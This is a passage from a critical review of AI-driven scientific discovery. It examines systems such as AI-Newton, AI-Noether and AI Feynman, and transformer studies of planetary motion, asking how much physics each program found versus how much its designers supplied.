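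How much the system discovers depends on which of its three tools it uses:

- **For moving objects**, existing software finds and tracks each object and returns its x and y coordinates.
- **For continuous patterns**, such as chemical waves, the tool treats the brightness of each pixel as the variable and calculates how it varies across the image.
- **For complicated real recordings**, an autoencoder learns the variables. Once the agents have a candidate equation, further training favours variables that obey it.

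The first two tools supply the variables, leaving only the search for equations. Pixel2Phys found all the correct terms for four of five simulated videos of moving objects. On the fifth, which showed a glider, it missed the true equation and included three wrong terms, yet its predictions over 1,000 steps were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9995. Champion and colleagues' method, which had to learn its own variables, scored between 0.005 and 0.36 on the five videos. Much of that gap comes from tracking the objects.

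The third tool is closer to discovering variables. The researchers used it on six real videos, four of swirls forming behind an obstacle in a flow and two of an oscillating chemical reaction. It had the lowest errors of the systems they compared. But because the videos were short, they trained each system on an entire video and then tested whether it could reproduce that same video from the first frame. This shows that a compact equation can summarise a recording, but gives little evidence about whether it would predict a second recording of the same phenomenon.

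Li, Yao and colleagues also state that the system can discover variables and equations beyond those in the language model's training data. Their main tests do not show this, because the equations for the objects and chemical waves were standard ones that GPT-4o could have been trained on.

### New to the program and new to science

A variable can be new to the program that finds it or new to science. Mars's Sun-centred angle was new only to SciNet, since no input column contained it but astronomers had used it for centuries. The forces in the graph network's messages were also missing from the input but already known to physicists. These results partly answer Hempel's doubt, because a general training procedure produced terms that were absent from the description of the data. But people recognised those terms by comparing them with quantities they already knew, which they couldn't do for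 a variable that is new to science.

The dark-matter formula is new to science, but it starts from existing variables. The simulation supplied the masses and positions of halos, which are summaries that people designed. The formula's weighted sum e could become a useful derived quantity if cosmologists find other uses for it.

The best candidates for variables that are new in both senses come from videos of systems whose variables nobody knew. Chen and colleagues' program returned 8 variables for an air dancer (a small fabric figure that flails above a fan), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. These variables are hard to evaluate, partly because the lava lamp and fire results each came from a single YouTube video and may partly reflect that particular lamp or fireplace. Nobody has said what any of the variables measure, and they change each time the program is restarted, so there is no fixed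 quantity to name.

Conductance had an advantage here, although BACON's method was far cruder. Each wire's conductance stayed the same when the battery changed, so anyone could use that value in a new circuit. A variable from the lava lamp would need to do something similar, such as predicting how another lamp behaves when it is heated more.

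## Programs that build and reuse their own concepts

Most of the programs described so far treat each data set as a separate problem, so nothing they define in one is available in the next. A few recent programs keep the quantities they define and reuse them in later problems, as physicists do with mass and energy.

### How AI-Newton defines and uses mass

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that works through a collection of simulated mechanics experiments. It has data on the positions of balls, the lengths of springs and the time on a clock, but not on mass, force or energy. It stores every concept it defines as a short expression in a formal language. Velocity, for example, is dx[i]/dt for every ball i.

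Mass needs a different kind of definition, because two balls of different mass can follow the same path. AI-Newton stores a procedure for measuring it, which is to hang the ball from a standard spring and record how far the spring stretches. If ball A stretches the spring by 2 cm and ball B by 6 cm, their masses are 2 and 6. To use mass in another experiment, the program first measures each ball this way.

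The order of discoveries varies from run to run, but a typical route from mass to Newton's second law goes like this:

1. **Collisions.** Ball A hits ball B at 4 metres per second and bounces back at 2, while B moves off at 2. The total of mv² is 2 × 16 = 32 before the collision and 2 × 4 + 6 × 4 = 32 afterwards. The program stores this constant total, which is twice the kinetic energy, as a concept.
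2. **Springs.** When a ball is attached to a spring, mv² is no longer constant. The program tries adding simple terms to the old law and finds that mv² + k(ΔL)² is constant, where ΔL is the spring's stretch and k is its stiffness, another property that the program has defined.
3. **Gravity.** Further terms extend the law to falling balls and to planets, which gives conservation of energy for all the experiments.
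4. **Forces.** The rate at which a potential energy V changes with position is a force. The program builds up a law for acceleration by adding such forces one at a time and arrives at m·aₓ + (∇V_k)ₓ + (∇V_g)ₓ = 0, where V_k and V_g are the potential energies of springs and gravity. This is Newton's second law, apart from a factor of 2 in the program's conventions.

Reuse shortens the work on hard problems. The equation for a ball tied to a spring on a tilted plane includes three numbers for the plane's tilt and is several times as long as the general law. AI-Newton can derive this equation from the general law instead of searching for it.

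The program had 46 experiments to choose from. It favoured those that had recently been productive or that it had rarely tried, and a time limit restricted it to simple ones at first. In runs of up to 1,200 trials, it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average. It still found the important laws when some of the experiments were removed at random.

AI-Newton's mass is a latent variable of the same type as BACON's conductance, a number attached to a named object. The advance is that a number defined with a hanging spring also works in collisions and orbits, whereas conductance only predicted more currents. (Taken literally, the definition requires hanging planets from a spring, which is possible only in a simulation.)

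AI-Newton can also define mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. The stretch of a hanging spring measures how strongly gravity pulls on the ball, while the oscillation measures how strongly the ball resists acceleration. The program detected that the two definitions give equivalent numbers, but it could only discard one as a duplicate. Einstein took the same equality as a clue that gravity and acceleration are closely related, which led him to general relativity.

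### What AI-Newton started with

Fang and colleagues say that AI-Newton starts without prior physical knowledge. Its designers did supply:

- the types of object (balls, springs, inclined planes and clocks) and how they connect in each experiment;
- arithmetic, whole-number powers, and rates of change with time and position;
- templates for concepts, including a formula for one object, a sum over objects, a universal constant, and a property that a standard experiment measures;
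- two forms of law, in which an expression either stays constant or equals zero;
- rules for turning a constant expression into a concept, trying a law in other experiments, and repairing a failed law by adding terms.

Nothing on this list mentions mass or energy, so the claim holds for the names and formulas of physical quantities. It is less convincing for their general form, because the program needs little more than the template for measured properties to reach mass, and the search for constants supplies the idea of conservation. The designers also defined rates of change on a slope to exclude the direction in which the plane pushes. This automatically reduces gravity to the part that acts along the slope, a step physics students have to learn.

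The choice of experiments also helped. They involved only springs, weight and gravitational attraction, all of which conserve mechanical energy. None included friction, which would have required a concept of heat. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that AI-Newton's language cannot easily express ideas such as inertia or the principles of quantum mechanics.

### Building a law in layers

In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) reuse quantities within a single problem. Their method, Chain of Symbolic Regression, first combines the data columns into a smaller set of unitless quantities. It then uses PySR to look for intermediate quantities from which a simple polynomial can predict the target. These become the inputs to the next search. The method can also look for combinations that stay constant, or rescale both sides of a law to simplify it.

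For gravitation, the columns were two masses M and m, their separation R, the orbital period T and the force F. On data from binary stars and planets outside the solar system, the program found the reduced mass μ = mM/(m + M) and two laws:

F = 4π²μR/T² and (M + m)T²/R³ = 4π²/G.

Substituting the second formula into the first removes T and gives F = GMm/R², Newton's law of gravitation. But Xia and Zhang calculated the forces from the orbits using Newton's second law rather than taking them from measurements, so the first formula mostly recovers that calculation.

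The method's other tests used data from engineering and fluid mechanics:

| Problem | Intermediate quantities | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Rayleigh number | A straight-line law for heat flow |
| Flow in rough pipes | Reynolds number, relative roughness | Average error of 2.88%, against 3.55% for an earlier formula |
| Laser melting a hole in metal | Modified "keyhole number" | R² of 0.982, against 0.977 |
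| Air flow past a cone and a blunt body | Separate terms for viscous and other effects | One formula for both shapes, with different constants |

The result for heated fluids is weaker than it looks. Xia and Zhang report that a previously overlooked quantity a, the fluid's thermal expansion coefficient times the temperature difference, reveals a deeper law:

Nu·a = 0.063·(Ra·a³)^(1/3).

Nu measures heat flow, and Ra is the Rayleigh number, which compares buoyancy with the effects that oppose it. The cube root of a³ is a, so a cancels and leaves Nu = 0.063·Ra^(1/3), which has the form of the classical law. Multiplying the two axes of a graph by a and a³ moves every point parallel to the line, which can make a curve look straighter without improving predictions of Nu.

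The laser experiments produced a better candidate for a useful new quantity, the modified keyhole number Ke/(1 + Ke·X). Ke is the laser's energy relative to the heat the metal can absorb, and X depends mainly on the metal's thermal properties. The modified number cut the upper bound on the error for aluminium by about 43 per cent. Xia and Zhang also value X because it sorts the three metals they studied, but almost any property that differs between metals would do that.

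These intermediate quantities are derived, and several already had names. Xia and Zhang state that the method finds relationships among concepts people have specified, such as force, and does not create new concepts. They also sometimes relied on physical intuition to choose between mathematically equivalent formulas.

### Connecting a formula to a theory

A formula can fit the data without being connected to what scientists already know. *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021) combines symbolic regression with a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a statement follows from given axioms. Symbolic regression proposes formulas, and the prover tries to derive each one from a background theory. If it can't, the system estimates how far the formula is from one that the theory implies, including at points between the measurements.

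None of the formulas AI-Descartes fitted to data on planets and binary stars could be derived from the axioms, although some were close to Kepler's third law. It did not find Einstein's formula for the slowing of moving clocks, but comparing its formulas with Newtonian and relativistic axioms showed which theory explained the data better. It did prove a formula for how gases stick to surfaces from the axioms it was given. AI-Hilbert, a later system, uses axioms to restrict which formulas the search considers. Both systems rely on people to supply an adequate theory beforehand.

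Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *AI Noether*. Their program receives an incomplete theory and a formula that the theory cannot explain, and looks for a missing axiom. Inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact is called abduction. Every axiom and formula must be a polynomial equation.

Their main example is Kepler's third law for two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distances d₁ and d₂ from their centre of mass. The full theory has five axioms:

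1. (d₁ + d₂)²·F_g = G·m₁·m₂ (gravitational force)
2. F_c = m₂·d₂·ω² (centrifugal force)
3. F_g = F_c (the forces balance)
4. ω·p = 1 (orbital frequency and period, in units that absorb the 2π)
5. m₁·d₁ = m₂·d₂ (centre of mass)

Together they imply Kepler's law, G(m₁ + m₂)p² = (d₁ + d₂)³. Suppose the gravity axiom is missing but Kepler's law is known. The missing axiom can be found by hand:

- Axioms 2, 3 and 4 give F_g = m₂d₂/p².
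- Using Kepler's law to replace p² gives F_g = G·m₂·d₂(m₁ + m₂)/(d₁ + d₂)³.
- Axiom 5 implies that d₂(m₁ + m₂) = m₁(d₁ + d₂), so F_g = G·m₁·m₂/(d₁ + d₂)².

AI-Noether uses a more general procedure. It takes all solutions that satisfy both Kepler's law and the remaining axioms and splits them into four groups. Three are degenerate cases, such as both masses being zero. The fourth contains ordinary orbits, which the program describes with ten equations. The program then adds candidate equations to the incomplete theory one at a time and tests whether Kepler's law follows. The only candidate it returned was the law of gravitation.

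An added axiom cannot introduce a new term. In this example, F_g still appeared in the force-balance axiom, so the program only had to find what it equals. Srivastava and colleagues also removed the gravity and force-balance axioms together, which left no mention of F_g. The program then returned (d₁ + d₂)²·F_c = G·m₁·m₂, which has the right mathematical form but describes the centrifugal force. The program had no way to propose a separate force.

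When a single axiom was missing, the program almost always recovered it, but when two or three were missing, it recovered only 37 of 100 sets. A person may still need to interpret a successful answer. With axiom 4 missing, the program also proposed ω·p = −1, which implies Kepler's law just as well because the law depends only on p².

### Concept formation as a set of rules

Aguilar and Aguirre have also tried to define concept formation using type theory, a branch of logic that assigns each term a type and specifies how types combine. They treat some discoveries as changes in a term's type, and their main example is Einstein's path to the relativity of time.

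In 1895 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz used a quantity called local time, t′ = t − ux/c², where u is the relative speed of the Earth and a star, x is position and c is the speed of light. He considered it a mathematical device. It helped him explain stellar aberration, the fact that astronomers must tilt their telescopes slightly because the Earth is moving. Aguilar and Aguirre reconstruct Einstein's reasoning as follows:

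1. Local time has the type "artificial".
2. A light wave calculated from local time is therefore artificial too.
3. The calculated wave is identical to the tilted wave that astronomers observe, which has the type "empirical".
4. The calculated wave therefore has both types.
5. Working backwards, local time has both types as well, so it may be real time.

They then had a program search for an eight-step version of this argument. With restrictions on the order of steps, the best search method succeeded every time after about 35 attempts. Without them, the best method needed about 558 attempts, and the other two methods succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time even after 1,000.

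The program started with the formula for local time and the conclusion it had to reach, so it introduced no new term and only changed a label. The change was not trivial, because reinterpreting Lorentz's formula was an important part of Einstein's achievement. But Aguilar and Aguirre's rules don't explain why he reinterpreted it, because one rule gives a term both types, another rejects one of two conflicting terms, and both apply in the same circumstances.

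Aguilar and Aguirre's other example, a thought experiment from Einstein's teenage years, shows the problem. Einstein imagined catching up with a light wave, which should then look frozen. At any single instant, a frozen wave and a moving one have the same formula. One rule leads to the conclusion that the wave is both moving and frozen, and the other to the conclusion that frozen waves are impossible. Aguilar and Aguirre choose the second because Einstein was already convinced of it. They suggest that future versions could assign probabilities to the alternatives, depending on how bold the reasoner is.

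### Concept formation as a change of vocabulary

Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, define discovery as a change to a system's schema or to the tests that its results have to pass. The schema lists the types of object the system can represent and the operations it can perform on them. Finding new combinations within a schema counts only as search. To detect a discovery, they translate all the earlier results into the new schema and look for anything that the translation alone does not supply.

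They apply this to a program that predicts which parts of a protein are most flexible. One component proposes formulas, and another picks proteins on which the current formula is likely to fail. The program accepts a revision only if it reduces the number of bits needed to state both the formula and its errors. The final formula was

flexibility = −0.13 + 0.22·φ·ψ,

where φ depends on how soft the protein's structure is at that point, and ψ on how much the point takes part in the protein's slowest collective motion. The last revision saved 54.3 bits.

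The product φ·ψ is at most a derived quantity. Wang and Buehler call it a new type because the earlier schema had no operation that combined φ and ψ, but PySR routinely tries products, and the cell-division formula of 2017 was also a product of two given variables. If the program's designers had included multiplication in the original schema, finding the same formula would count as search. Multiplication may not even have been new to the program, since Wang and Buehler list another product among the additions in its first revision.

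The same ambiguity applies to AI-Newton. Adding mass is a discovery if the schema is the list of concepts the program has defined so far, but none of its 90 or so concepts is a discovery if the schema is the language in which it writes definitions. Wang and Buehler's definition is useful for recording what changed, but someone still has to decide what counts as the schema.

Their other case study compares two descriptions of a network of 12 fibres. A model based on the fibres' directions and the network's stiffness predicted its response to stretching far better than the number of fibres did. The number of fibres was easy to beat because it stays at 12 however far the network stretches. The direction measure is also a standard formula, which the program applied to angles it was given. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) objects to the framework more broadly, arguing that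 showing a result is new to a schema does not show how strong a claim the evidence supports.

### Whether new concepts need new experiments

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems*, argue that recovering an equation is not an end in itself. They connect new concepts with closed-loop discovery, where each experiment's results help decide what to try next. They also note that different equations can produce motions that nobody can tell apart over a limited time, especially when the data are noisy or incomplete.

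Experiments can help a program find concepts such as mass. A recording of one ball oscillating on one horizontal spring, however long, gives only the ratio of the spring's stiffness to the ball's mass, because doubling both leaves the motion unchanged. Attaching a different ball to the same spring shows how the two masses compare. AI-Newton relies on such comparisons, although it chooses from experiments that people designed.

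*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) describes a program that looks for experiments that could reveal a structure missing from all of its current models. In tests on dynamical systems and simulated physics worlds, choosing experiments this way improved both its predictions and its recovery of the correct structure. If the program's library of terms cannot express the missing mechanism, it can report that the library is insufficient, but people have to extend it.

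Some major discoveries did not need this kind of loop. Adams and Le Verrier could not experiment on planets when they inferred that Neptune existed. Einstein later said that the observations that influenced him most were stellar aberration and Hippolyte Fizeau's measurements of the speed of light in moving water, and that "they were enough". Astronomers had known about aberration since 1727, and Lorentz had these observations and the formula for local time.

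The case for repeated experiments is therefore strongest for latent variables such as mass, where several answers can fit passive data equally well. It is weaker for new frameworks. To conclude that local time was real, Lorentz needed to consider that interpretation rather than measure aberration again.

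## Planetary motion as a test of what was found and what was supplied

Researchers have tried to rediscover the laws of planetary motion with most of the methods described so far. BACON found Kepler's third law from columns of distances and periods, and AI-Noether recovered the law of gravitation from an incomplete theory. Several groups have since started from tables of positions and looked for the shape of an orbit or the force behind it. These attempts all sought the same few laws, so comparing them shows how much each result depended on the data and assumptions that people supplied.

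### Mars and the Moon with AI Feynman

Kepler's first law, published in 1609, states that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a point to one side of the centre. Let r be the planet's distance from the Sun and θ its angle around the Sun, starting from the farthest point of the orbit. Then

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 − e·cos θ),

where a is half the length of the ellipse and e, the eccentricity, measures how far it departs from a circle. For Mars, e is about 0.093.

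Udrescu and Tegmark used Kepler's work on Mars to motivate AI Feynman but did not report trying the program on it. Khoo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Celestial Machine Learning*, did. They used the Rudolphine Tables, which Kepler published in 1627, and gave the program two columns for Mars, the distance r and the angle θ. They ran it four times:

| Angle supplied as | Functions allowed | Most accurate formula of its type | Ellipse? |
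|---|---|---|---|
| θ | All | r = 0.02θ³ − 0.09θ² − 0.01θ + 1.67 | No |
| θ | No exponentials or logarithms | The same cubic | No |
| sin θ and cos θ | All | r = 1/(0.6624 − 0.0613·cos θ) | Yes |
| sin θ and cos θ | No exponentials or logarithms | The same ellipse | Yes |

The last two rows correspond to e = 0.0925 and a = 1.52 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, both close to the modern values. The program could use trigonometric functions in all four runs, but it found the ellipse only when the researchers had already applied them to the angle. Banning exponentials and logarithms mostly saved time, but it also removed a rival formula, r = 1.514·exp(0.0931·cos θ), which differs from the ellipse by less than 0.3 per cent everywhere on the orbit.

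The origin of the table is a bigger problem. Khoo and colleagues state that it assumes only that Mars moves around the Sun in a plane. But Kepler published it 18 years after the ellipse, and it has a row for every whole degree of an auxiliary angle E, which is not how observations arrive. On an ellipse, r = a(1 + e·cos E). Setting a = 1.5235 and e = 0.09265 gives:

| E | Distance in Kepler's table | Distance from the formula |
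|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.59407 | 1.59408 |
| 61° | 1.59193 | 1.59193 |
| 91° | 1.52104 | 1.52104 |
| 92° | 1.51857 | 1.51857 |

Kepler had calculated these distances from the ellipse, so AI Feynman recovered the formula that had produced its data. The test did not cover the years of work Kepler needed to get from observations to an ellipse.

Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023), in a second paper called *Celestial Machine Learning*, tried to include more of that work. They began with the directions and apparent sizes of Mars and the Sun as seen from the Earth in 1601 and 1602, which they obtained from NASA. They converted these into three sets of coordinates, centred on the Earth, the Sun and Mars, and had AI Feynman look for a formula for r in each. They then merged the three Pareto fronts. Seven of the nine formulas on the merged front used Sun-centred coordinates, and the shortest of the seven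 was

r = √(x² + 1.178·y²).

The researchers present this as the program discovering that Mars moves around the Sun. But they had asked it for the distance between Mars and the Sun, which is easiest to calculate from coordinates centred on the Sun. The formula also isn't the equation of an ellipse. Their coordinates were aligned with the Earth's equator, where Mars's height z is nearly proportional to y. Pythagoras's theorem, r² = x² + y² + z², then becomes roughly r² = x² + 1.2y², whatever the shape of the orbit.

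The Moon is a harder case than Mars because the Sun's gravity noticeably disturbs its orbit. In *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*, Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula that astronomers have long used to correct for the Moon's uneven speed. M is the angle the Moon would have reached if it moved at constant speed on a circle. On its elliptical orbit, the Moon runs ahead of M and then falls behind, by up to about 6°. This difference is the equation of the centre, and its largest term is 2e·sin M, in radians, where e is the orbit's eccentricity.

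The researchers took hourly positions for 2024 from NASA and prepared them in several steps:

1. They found the plane of the orbit and converted the positions to coordinates in that plane.
2. They cut the year into 14 separate cycles.
3. They calculated M from the time since the Moon was last closest to the Earth.
4. They calculated the Moon's angle on its ellipse using Kepler's first and second laws.
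5. They subtracted M from that angle, which gave the column for AI Feynman to explain.

Given M itself as input, the program returned formulas such as −0.4M and M/(M² + 2) − 0.22. Given sin M, sin 2M and sin 3M, it returned 0.1095·sin M, which implies an eccentricity of 0.0548, compared with the accepted average of 0.0549.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the fourth step had put Kepler's laws into the target column and the third set of inputs already contained the answer apart from its coefficient. The program also returned three longer formulas that fitted the data better. Two of them, 0.1143·sin M and 0.1147·sin M, imply an eccentricity of 0.057. Shah and colleagues picked out the formula that came closest to the known value, which they could not have done for an unknown law. They acknowledge that AI Feynman could not work out suitable coordinates itself, and propose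 an extension that would try several reference frames automatically.

### A graph network that inferred masses

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) looked for the force behind the orbits. They applied symbolic regression to what a graph network had learned, a method that Cranmer and colleagues had tested on simulated particles.

The data covered the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. The network received the displacement between each pair of bodies and had to predict every body's acceleration. Its designers built in a good deal of mechanics:

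- Forces act between pairs of bodies, and the forces on each body add up.
- The two forces in a pair are equal and opposite (Newton's third law).
- A body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by a number that belongs to that body (Newton's second law).
- Moving the whole system to another place makes no difference.

They also rotated the data at random during training, so that the network would learn that direction makes no difference either. It still had to learn how the force varies with displacement and what each body's number was, except for the Sun's, which the researchers fixed at 1.

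People call that number mass, and the built-in laws largely ensure that it is. If two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, then m₁a₁ = −m₂a₂, the relation the experimenter with blocks and a spring used to define mass. For example, if a planet accelerates towards its moon a thousandth as fast as the moon accelerates towards it, then the planet's number must be a thousand times the moon's.

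After training, the numbers differed from the true masses by 9.1 per cent on average. The researchers gave PySR 500 examples of the forces the network had computed, along with the numbers it had learned. Of more than a hundred million formulas that PySR tried, the one with the best score was

**F** = −G·m₁·m₂·**r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r is its length. This is Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with this formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits for longer than the network did before going wrong.

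Some masses remained poorly determined, including those of Mercury, Venus and small moons such as Phoebe. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it has to be inferred almost entirely from the body's pull on others. These planets and moons had too little effect on the other bodies in the data for that. Lemos and colleagues describe this as a failure of identifiability, and a better network could not have fixed it with the same data.

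This is a much stronger result than the ellipse for Mars. The program found both the masses and the inverse-square rule together, and neither was in the input. The masses are latent variables that work across many pairs of bodies. But the program had a place for them before training began, just as BACON had a rule that attached a number to each wire. Unlike the program, Newton also had to find the second and third laws.

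The data also made the task easier. NASA calculates the half-hourly positions of the 31 bodies, which Lemos and colleagues call observations, with a model of the solar system that already includes the law of gravitation and has been fitted to actual observations. The program therefore had much cleaner data than Newton did, although the forces still differed greatly in size and some bodies were missing from the table.

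### A transformer that predicted orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on planetary motion without supplying the physics. They trained it to continue sequences of planetary positions the way a language model continues text.

Each sequence described a different simulated solar system with one to ten planets, at intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to predict the bins for the next position. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers and was trained on 10 million sequences totaling 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads.

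The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stood still. Kepler's laws also predict orbits very well, but they don't include force. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had gone further and learned something like Newton's mechanics.

#### The inductive bias probe

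They tested this by teaching the trained network many small new tasks and looking at how it generalised. They call the method an **inductive bias probe**. It is easiest to follow in one of their simpler tests, where a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting from the first. A different transformer learned from sequences of moves, each of which was left, right or stay. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second square. The probe then works like this:

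1. Give each square a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Train a copy of the network briefly on 100 sequences, each with the label of the square where it ends.
3. Record what the copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Start again with a fresh copy and new random labels, 100 times in all.

If the network keeps track of the square, it should always make the same prediction for two sequences that end on the same square, and often make different predictions for two that end on different squares. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored only 0.48 for the first property and 0.68 for the second, even though the move it rated most likely was always legal.

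This may be because the three middle squares allow the same moves, so the network can avoid illegal moves by tracking only whether the counter is at one of the two ends. Vafa and colleagues found that the network was more likely to confuse squares with the same legal moves. They saw the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network often got the position of the pieces wrong but the list of legal moves right.

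The state that should matter for planets consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of that state, and compared the network with a program that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The probe can detect only concepts the tester has specified. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes it as a test bed for problems whose true model is already known. A poor score rules out that model as the basis for the network's generalisations, but doesn't show what the network uses instead.

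#### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, and then had PySR look for a formula that would reproduce its predictions from the two masses and the distance. They did this for five samples of solar systems. The correct answer is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². One sample gave

F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂),

and another gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which the distance has no effect at all. When they used a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR found the correct law in all five samples.

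The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. That wording is a little misleading, because all five samples were drawn at random from one trained network's predictions. More likely, no short formula fitted those predictions, so PySR returned a different bad approximation each time.

The positions also may not have contained enough information to determine the force. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000 in these simulations. But a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, which is also why Lemos and colleagues could not infer Mercury's mass. The transformer was not given the masses, unlike the program that found the correct law. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated for this by including the force at two moments of every test orbit in the training data.

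Two of their other tests are harder to explain away. In one, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, so that both moved visibly. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong. In the other, they used the planets of our solar system and rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. They gave the network the correct force at 1 per cent of the positions. It predicted the rest poorly, whereas a method that copied the answer from the most similar known states did well.

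They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor. These models are well behind current ones, so the result is of little use for judging language models now.

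### Ellipses and forces inside a network

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues offered an explanation for the transformer's failure and a fix. They made three changes to its training.

**Continuous coordinates.** Vafa's transformer represented each of the 7,000 bins by a list of 768 numbers that started out random. At first, these numbers did not indicate that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 12, so the network had to learn the layout of space from the data. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this layout only roughly. The best weighted sum of a bin's numbers matched the bin's true coordinate with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network cannot calculate 1/r² accurately from such imprecise positions.

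Using fewer bins helps. In a simpler test with waves, doubling the number of bins meant the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn the layout equally well. Supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem altogether.

Vafa and colleagues found that ordinary numbers worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up as the network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the Sun or flies away. They added random errors to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for such errors. With this change and the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

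Even then, the network did not learn forces. The last change limited its context, the number of past positions it could use, to two.

An example shows why two positions might lead to forces. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a Sun at the origin, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and we record its position every 0.2 units of time.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Previous position | 0.980 | −0.199 |
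| Current position | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Next position if it kept moving in a straight line | 1.020 | 0.199 |
| Actual next position | 0.980 | 0.199 |

The planet ends up 0.040 from the straight-line position, toward the Sun. This correction is the planet's acceleration, or gravitational force per unit of mass, multiplied by the square of the time step, 1 × 0.2². A network that is given only two positions can easily extend the line, but it also has to calculate the correction.

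To see what the networks had learned, the researchers looked for weighted sums of their internal numbers that matched either the force or the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | Match with force (R²) | Match with ellipse (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. A Keplerian representation describes the whole path with a few fixed numbers and predicts by moving the planet further along it. A Newtonian representation describes how the motion changes from one moment to the next and predicts by applying the same rule repeatedly. With 100 slightly noisy positions, fitting an ellipse averages out much of the noise, while errors in a step-by-step calculation accumulate. This is a good reason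 to expect a network trained only to predict orbits to use ellipses.

The result answers part of Vafa and colleagues' challenge by showing that an ordinary transformer can contain an accurate representation of force without being trained on forces. But the problem was easier than theirs, because every simulated planet orbited a Sun of the same mass and the force per unit of mass therefore depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the star's mass varied tenfold, and the network had to infer it from the motion.

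How much physics the researchers supplied is open to argument. In the version they presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, Liu and colleagues describe their assumptions as simple and general, and say that such assumptions need not contain much about the law itself. That is fair for the first two, which would suit almost any moving object. The third, which allows exactly two past positions, is more specific. It amounts to assuming that a planet's position and velocity determine its acceleration, which is a large part of Newton's second law, and the researchers chose two because they knew this.

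Someone who did not know it would probably have chosen the context length that gave the most accurate predictions. That was the long context, which produced a network that represented ellipses, so they would have discarded the network that represented force.

Reading the force out of the network also required prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues calculated the true force at each point and searched the network's layers for a match. They acknowledge that this works only if people already know what to look for, and that a fully automatic system would need another component to search for simple laws inside the network. Lemos and colleagues had such a component in PySR, but they already knew where to apply it, because they had designed one part of their network to calculate forces.

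A match of this kind doesn't show that the network uses the quantity to make its predictions. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and next-position training, but also trained the network to predict physical quantities. Adding angular momentum improved its long-range orbits, even though the network did not use that extra output when it generated them. But a more accurate reading of a physical quantity did not automatically come with more reliable orbits. The researchers also supplied the angular momentum themselves, calculating the correct values from the simulated masses and velocities.

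### What accurate prediction shows about concepts

The table below sets the main attempts side by side.

| | Input | Built in | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues, Mars | Distance and angle from the Sun | Sun-centred coordinates, sine and cosine of the angle | An ellipse |
| Shah and colleagues, Moon | Sines of the steady angle M | Kepler's laws, used to prepare the target | The main term of the equation of the centre |
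| Lemos and colleagues | Displacements and accelerations of 31 bodies | Newton's second and third laws | The law of gravitation and the masses |
| Vafa and colleagues | Positions sorted into bins | Almost no physics | Accurate orbits, no usable force |
| Liu and colleagues | The last two positions, as ordinary numbers | Motion depends only on position and velocity | Less accurate orbits, a readable force |

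The programs produced recognisable physics when researchers had supplied some of it. Their outputs still went beyond what was supplied, since Newton's second and third laws do not imply an inverse-square force or the mass of Jupiter. But none of the programs arrived at force by trying to predict orbits alone.

One reason is that the data may not distinguish between laws. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to it. If the two forces are equal at a given distance, a planet on a circular orbit of that radius moves identically under either, so even a perfect recording of its motion, however long, could not distinguish them.

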